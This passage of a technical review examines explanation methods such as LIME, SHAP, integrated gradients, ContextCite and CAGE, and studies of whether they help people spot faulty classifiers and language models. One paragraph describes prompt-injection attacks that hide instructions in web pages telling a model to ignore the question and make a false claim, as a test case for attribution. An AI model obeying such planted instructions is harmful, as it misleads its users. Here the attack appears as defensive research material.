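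Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two datasets, and only LIME on the census data produced a clear improvement (p = 0.014). If no explanation had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. The margins of error are also wide, so the experiment may have been too small to detect some useful effects.

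One film review shows why LIME may help less with text. The network had classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film, "rich with human events", as positive. An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network classified it as negative. LIME had given the three original words weights smaller than 0.04, with a constant term of 0.91, so a student relying on those weights would have expected no change. LIME also had no weight for "devoid", which was not in the original sentence. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students predicted the change in only 7 of 13 responses.

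The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the network's reasons. LIME and the combined explanations received the highest ratings on both datasets, but higher ratings did not reliably go with correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 changed the chance of a correct answer by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

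Some of the results may have been disappointing because students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates learning and testing to reduce this problem.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a readable additive model of the kind Rudin recommends. The researchers had planted four errors in the data and asked about each affected feature. They counted an error as found if a participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish to test further.

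| Planted error | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| One employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

That makes 11 discoveries out of a possible 44, or a quarter, even by this generous standard. Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 issues per person, but they also count two questions of a different kind. Ten participants commented on whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

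Many participants explained the oddities away. One noticed the strange effect of being 38, was "not sure why", and concluded that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. This participant was using the readable model, so replacing SHAP would not have prevented the mistake. Several others trusted SHAP because it was popular, although they did not fully understand its numbers. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

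Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those using the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those using SHAP. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, though they compared two particular software packages, so the results may reflect the design of the charts as well as the methods.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

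Kaur's participants at least knew which features to look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice a fault without being warned that there might be one. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

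Some of the classifiers were sound. Others relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, scores for concepts chosen in advance (a method called TCAV), the most influential training examples, or only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible signals of this kind. The median recommendations were:

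| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned people to reject a faulty classifier, and that only concept scores led warned people to do so. This slightly understates the effect of the heat maps. People with SmoothGrad gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound one, while unwarned people without explanations rated both at 4. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but a median of 3 would not stop a company from releasing the classifier.

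The human experiment did not include integrated gradients, but a separate test on hand X-rays did. The researchers trained a network to estimate the age group of the bones and put a hospital tag on every training picture from one group, so that the network learned to recognise the tag. They compared the integrated gradients map with an ideal map highlighting only the tag. The average structural similarity was 0.67, which counts as moderate. When the network relied on a blurred background instead, the average similarity was only 0.19.

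A more serious problem arose when Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to pictures for a network that didn't use it. The integrated gradients map still had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag. A developer who suspected the tag could therefore mistake the map for confirmation. A more direct test is to add the tag to a picture and check whether the prediction changes, which is how they decided which networks were faulty. But this test also requires somebody to suspect the tag.

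Explanations can still reveal a fault that nobody suspected, as when Sundararajan and colleagues found a design flaw in their chemistry network. But they had invented integrated gradients and could inspect the network's design, so their success is weak evidence that an ordinary user would find such a flaw.

### Evidence from medicine

Results from medicine look more encouraging at first. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported an improvement and four found no significant change. In one of the 23, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps.

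A doctor who receives a good prediction together with a heat map may improve because of the prediction rather than the heat map. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a better design for separating these effects, revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* added explanations to an AI recommendation and found no significant change in the professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model reached the recommendation.

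Other medical studies measure approval. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports made from SHAP values increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The reports covered representative heartbeats, so the survey can't show whether the cardiologists would have trusted a faulty model less. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses at a hospital regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, but nobody tested whether the nurses read them correctly.

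LIME and integrated gradients have been shown to help people only in specific tasks. LIME has helped people reject or repair text classifiers that used obviously irrelevant words, and it probably helped students predict the outputs of a model of tabular data. Integrated gradients has helped people predict the outputs of a leaf classifier. In the text experiments, people already knew which features should not matter. They lack that knowledge when a fault is subtle or outside their field.

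### Whether a convincing but wrong explanation does harm

The survey by Kaur and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. For about half of the 197 participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. Few people in either group mentioned suspicion. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

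The rearranged charts were unfaithful, but they were not especially plausible. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examines plausibility, using explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. People who saw only the AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Explanations made people follow the AI more, but they increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. These were not LIME or SHAP explanations, but the paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often make people no more accurate than predictions alone.

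Experiments on whether explanations help people find faults need an AI that is wrong fairly often. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which used SHAP, researchers had to restrict a classifier's training to lower its accuracy to roughly that of people, who solved a little under 70% of cases. Simple models had exceeded 95%. When mistakes are that rare, following the AI is usually the right choice, and a convincing explanation does harm when it persuades people to accept one of the few wrong answers.

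None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an equally plausible unfaithful one, so the size of the harm is unknown. But people became more willing to follow wrong predictions, and they accepted models whose explanations were nonsense. The opposite error could also occur. If a heat map highlights the hospital tag when the network ignores it, a developer might discard a sound network.

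## Use on large language models

Most of the experiments with people used classifiers, which return one label per input. A large language model receives a prompt, which may include whole documents, and generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. Each step is a classification, so any method for classifiers can explain the choice of a single token, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

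A whole answer is harder to explain than a single predicted word because it may contain hundreds of predictions, each depending on the ones before it. The input features are words, which can't be dimmed like pixels. Running a model with billions of parameters also takes a lot of computation, and LIME would have to run it on thousands of altered copies of the input for every answer.

### Integrated gradients for words

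A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Integrated gradients moves these numbers from baseline values to their real ones, and the analyst adds up the results to get one attribution per token:

IG(token) = Σ_d (x_d − x′_d) × (average of ∂F/∂x_d along the path)

Here d indexes the numbers in the token's vector, and F is usually the probability of the next token or its logit, the raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Suppose the vector for "good" is (0.8, 0.2), the baseline is (0, 0), and the average gradients are 3 and −1. The attribution for "good" is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. Completeness still holds when the attributions are summed over all the tokens.

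Only the two ends of the path can correspond to text. Halfway along, "good" has become (0.4, 0.1), and almost certainly no token in the vocabulary has that vector. All the tokens move together, so the model receives an entire prompt of vectors it was never trained on. This is less of a problem for images, because a photograph at half brightness is still a photograph.

Researchers use several baselines. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses vectors of zeros, while Walker and Ewetz used the vector of the end-of-text token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens and an average, and warns that zeros may have no meaning for the model. Models are trained on text that contains the end-of-text token, but not on prompts made only of that token. As with images, changing the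 baseline changes the comparison that the attributions describe.

The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. If a prompt asks for a capital city, many of its words will raise the probability of "Paris" simply because they call for a city. To find out why the model preferred "Paris" to "Rome", we can explain the difference between the two probabilities. For a longer answer, F can be the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is a sum with one term per token:

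log p(answer) = Σ_t log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

Integrated gradients is linear, so with a fixed baseline it can explain each term separately and add up the attributions.

A single number per token can't show when words matter only in combination. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence.

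### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. An attribution method could show which of those examples influenced the answer. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR workshop, 2025) reports that integrated gradients reliably captures this influence. The paper also reports that later examples generally received higher attributions, which agreed with results from methods that don't use gradients.

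Ye and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They wrote prompts in which nearly all the examples fit two rules and only one shows which rule is correct. For instance, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first. A model that answers "iii" when given "i" must have used the decisive example, so a faithful explanation should rank that example near the top.

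The researchers tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on the tasks, created 360 questions per task, and excluded questions that the model answered wrongly. With ten examples in the prompt, an explanation that ranked them at random would put the decisive example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

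Erasing each example in turn and measuring the effect generally worked best. Ye and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because nobody can solve the task without the decisive example. The size of the plain gradient frequently identified the decisive example better than integrated gradients did. No method worked consistently across tasks and models, and gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models.

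The two methods were not tested in quite the same way. For the plain gradient, Ye and colleagues explained the difference between the right answer and the answer under the other rule, but for integrated gradients they explained only the right answer. The plain-gradient score also adds up absolute values, so tokens within an example cannot cancel each other out, as they can with the signed attributions from integrated gradients. The result is therefore evidence mainly against integrated gradients with its usual settings, including the zero baseline. It still conflicts with Datta and colleagues' general claim, because many analysts would use those settings.

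The higher attributions for later examples are also hard to interpret, because they could come from the model or from the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested several attribution methods on BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, and found that the methods tend to give higher attributions to certain positions in a text. The bias scores for sentence position ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, and integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.13. Both networks are small and don't generate text, so these results don't refute Datta and colleagues. Their findings also agree with those from methods that use no gradients, which makes it somewhat less likely that the pattern comes from the method.

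### Two ways of removing words

The result of a faithfulness test on a language model depends on what replaces the missing features, as it does for images. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured the size of this effect in *ICE*. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beat at preserving the prediction, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

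In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so the two selected words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. Replacing the other words instead gives a score of 0.61, so the selected words preserve only 39%. The win rate falls from 92% with deletion to 68% with replacement.

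Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on four tasks in English. These are some of the win rates for explanations based on attention weights:

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

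The first explanation is clearly better than chance by one test and worse than chance by the other. Changing the method of removal moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and trusting an explanation more when the results agree, as they do for Qwen.

With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had a win rate below 50%, meaning that they did worse than random selections more often than they did better. Fourteen of these used plain gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. A test without random selections can miss this, because deleting most of a text harms the prediction whichever words remain. In a preliminary test on reasoning steps, Llama-70B had a standard deletion score of 0.86 on film reviews, but the chosen steps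 beat only 20% of random choices.

The seven-model comparison covered only attention and plain gradients, so it doesn't rank integrated gradients or surrogates. But it weakens any claim about their faithfulness that relies on a single way of removing words, including claims based on the deletion results below.

### Following influence through the answer

When a model reasons in writing, its conclusion may depend on the prompt mostly through sentences it has already written. Suppose a prompt gives the number of shoes in a box and the number of boxes. The model first writes the total number of shoes, then the number of pairs. An explanation of the last sentence may assign most of the credit to the total, and we lose that credit if we keep only the attributions to the prompt.

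Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes the credit back. It uses any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose this gives:

| | Shoes per box | Number of boxes | Total written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total written by the model | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Number of pairs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

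The direct scores suggest that the number of boxes mattered three times as much as the shoes per box. CAGE divides the 0.6 for the total in the proportions of the first row. The shoes per box then receive 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and the number of boxes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which reverses their order. With all the scores in a matrix A, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence and A³ through two. The series ends because a sentence can affect only later ones.

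Setting negative scores to zero removes from the explanation any sentence that made the answer less likely, and the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores made the totals unstable when CAGE multiplied them through several steps.

CAGE was tested on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal part of the credit. Integrated gradients used 20 steps.

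| Method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, direct | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Sentence removal, direct | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Sentence removal with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

CAGE raised coverage by an average of 40% across five attribution methods. Most of the gain came from methods that remove or replace sentences, while integrated gradients gained only about 4%. Coverage is also closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it assumes the model should rely equally on every sentence a person considers relevant.

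The deletion tests are more direct. Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, and CAGE improved the result in all 80 comparisons in the main article, by 11% on average for two datasets of facts and questions and by 16% for mathematics. Integrated gradients with CAGE still did worse than sentence removal with CAGE every time. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the area under the curve was 0.412 for integrated gradients and 0.221 for sentence removal, where lower is better. The test favours sentence removal, which uses the same replacement token, but it also somewhat favours integrated gradients, which used that token's vector as its baseline.

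### Surrogates for the documents in a prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the surrogate approach to a common situation, in which a model answers a question using documents in the prompt. The components are sentences. ContextCite removes each one with probability 1/2, asks the model how probable its original answer would be with the shortened documents, and repeats this for other random selections. It then fits

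log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and the coefficient wᵢ is the sentence's attribution. The left side is the logit of p. A linear formula suits it better than p itself because it can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1.

For each selection, the model only computes the probability of the existing answer, which takes one pass through the network, instead of writing a new answer. The user can also choose one statement in the answer and explain only that.

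In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 queries were enough for ContextCite to handle a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results. ContextCite uses Lasso, which can succeed if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by counting the sentences whose removal would at least halve or double the answer's probability, and usually found few, even in long texts.

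The ContextCite paper measured the surrogate's accuracy by removing new random sets of sentences and comparing the order of its predictions with the order of the actual probabilities. The tests used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 queries, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attention weights, gradient sizes, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Using 64 to 256 queries could improve it further. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The comparison did not include integrated gradients. The test also removed sentences in the same random way as the fitting, so it doesn't show how well the surrogate predicts the effect of removing a single sentence.

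Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit is 4 if either is present and −4 if both are missing. Removing one sentence changes nothing, so a method that removes one at a time gives both an attribution of zero. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares to all four combinations gives each sentence a coefficient of 4, because the average logit is 4 with that sentence and 0 without it. The surrogate correctly identifies both sentences as relevant, but it predicts that removing one would lower the logit by 4, when the logit would not change.

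ContextCite also did well on a test where the cause of the model's answer was known. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page for a model to read, such as an order to ignore the question and make a false claim. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that ContextCite can find a single dominant cause, but weaker evidence that it can explain answers that combine many sentences.

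A sentence can lead a model to make a statement that the sentence does not support. If the model misread a figure, ContextCite should point to the sentence containing the figure, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. To check answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest and asked whether the statement followed from them. This identified wrong answers substantially better than giving Llama the whole text.

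In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduced the computation needed for each explanation by fitting one surrogate for many prompts. Their method, AT2, scores a sentence by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each of the model's attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. AT2 uses the same weights for every prompt and learns them by predicting the effects of removing sentences at random.

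Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 passes through the model. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of a single pass. ContextCite needs no such training but uses 32 passes per explanation, so AT2 requires less computation overall after about 2,000 explanations. AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates with many removals, both on documents and on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But it needs the model's attention weights, so an outside customer can't use it. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given text, although not every company provides that either.

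### Attribution inside the network

Researchers also apply these methods to a model's internal components, to learn how it reached an answer as well as which words it used. The simplest version, *layer conductance*, keeps the same path at the input but measures credit in a hidden layer. As the token vectors move from zeros to their real values, the numbers in the hidden layer change too. Layer conductance multiplies the gradient for each hidden number by its rate of change and adds up the products along the path. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses it to compare how much each position in a text contributes at each layer.

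In 2024, Michael Hanna and co-authors used integrated gradients to score the connections between a model's components. The direct way to test a connection is to replace the signal passing through it with the signal from a different prompt and measure the effect on the output, but this requires a separate run for every connection. Multiplying the difference between the two signals by the gradient gives a quick estimate for all of them, though saturation can make it inaccurate. Averaging the gradient along a path helps, as it does for inputs.

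Apollo Research's *Interpretability* defends using integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. It adds one requirement to the usual axioms. A hidden layer's coordinates are largely arbitrary, since we can rotate them and describe the same vector with different numbers. If we rotate them until the vector lies along one axis, that axis should receive all the credit, because the vector's other coordinates are zero. The post argues that only a straight integration path meets this requirement in every rotation.

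This argument is stronger for hidden layers than for ordinary inputs, because there is no reason to rotate inputs such as age and debt into each other. But the proof starts from Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed does not carry over directly to networks. Apollo Research also concedes that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Zero and the average activation are both possible, but with the average, the attributions may not add up correctly from one layer to the next, because a layer's average output often differs from its output for the average input.

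A commenter on the post objected that completeness is unnecessary and that gradients near the baseline are irrelevant. The discussion also compared the speed of integrated gradients with that of removing features. Removal is faster for testing one interaction because it takes only one run. By Apollo Research's count, scoring all the connections between two layers of 1,000 features each takes a million runs with removal, but 20,000 forward and backward runs with integrated gradients using 20 steps.

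In 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced some of a language model's layers with components made of more readable features, then traced influence through this replacement model. The replacement model is a surrogate for part of the network, so high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness here either. To reproduce the original model's output on a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for what the new components miss. If the original layer produces 10 and the readable features account for 8, the correction supplies the remaining 2, which the features do not explain.

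### Checking internal attributions by intervention

Working inside the network lets researchers change an internal feature and see what the model does. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* to check SHAP and integrated gradients on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one clear meaning.

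The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with 32,768 features for one of its layers. First, a probe, a simple classifier, was trained to predict from the features whether a film review is positive, and the attribution methods were used to explain it. Then each feature was raised separately inside GPT-2 to measure the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and the measured effects for 116 features. "Size" ignores whether an effect was positive or negative.

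| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The attributions were weakly related to the size of the effects but not detectably to their direction. For the small network, three attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

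That conclusion is well supported, but the poor result for direction is partly arithmetic. These attributions are averages over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, the average attribution of a feature with weight w is

w × (its average in the 2,000 reviews − its average in the background reviews)

The researchers drew both groups at random from the same collection, so the two averages differ mostly by chance. If a feature with a weight of 0.5 averages 0.201 in one group and 0.199 in the other, its attribution is positive, but swapping the groups would make it negative. The sign therefore carries almost no information about what the feature does. Attributions for individual reviews don't have this problem, and they predicted direction better than the averages did.

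The test also computes attributions for the probe but intervenes on GPT-2. The probe may rely on a feature that accompanies praise but that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word. In that case, even an attribution that described the probe perfectly would fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people usually want to understand the language model, not the probe, but it means that the low correlations don't measure the attribution methods alone.

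A further experiment tested SHAP on two known changes, using 100 pairs of sentences for each. When the researchers added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the opinion, it did so only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so they usually did affect the model. The researchers suggest that a deletion may change many features slightly, so no single one stands out.
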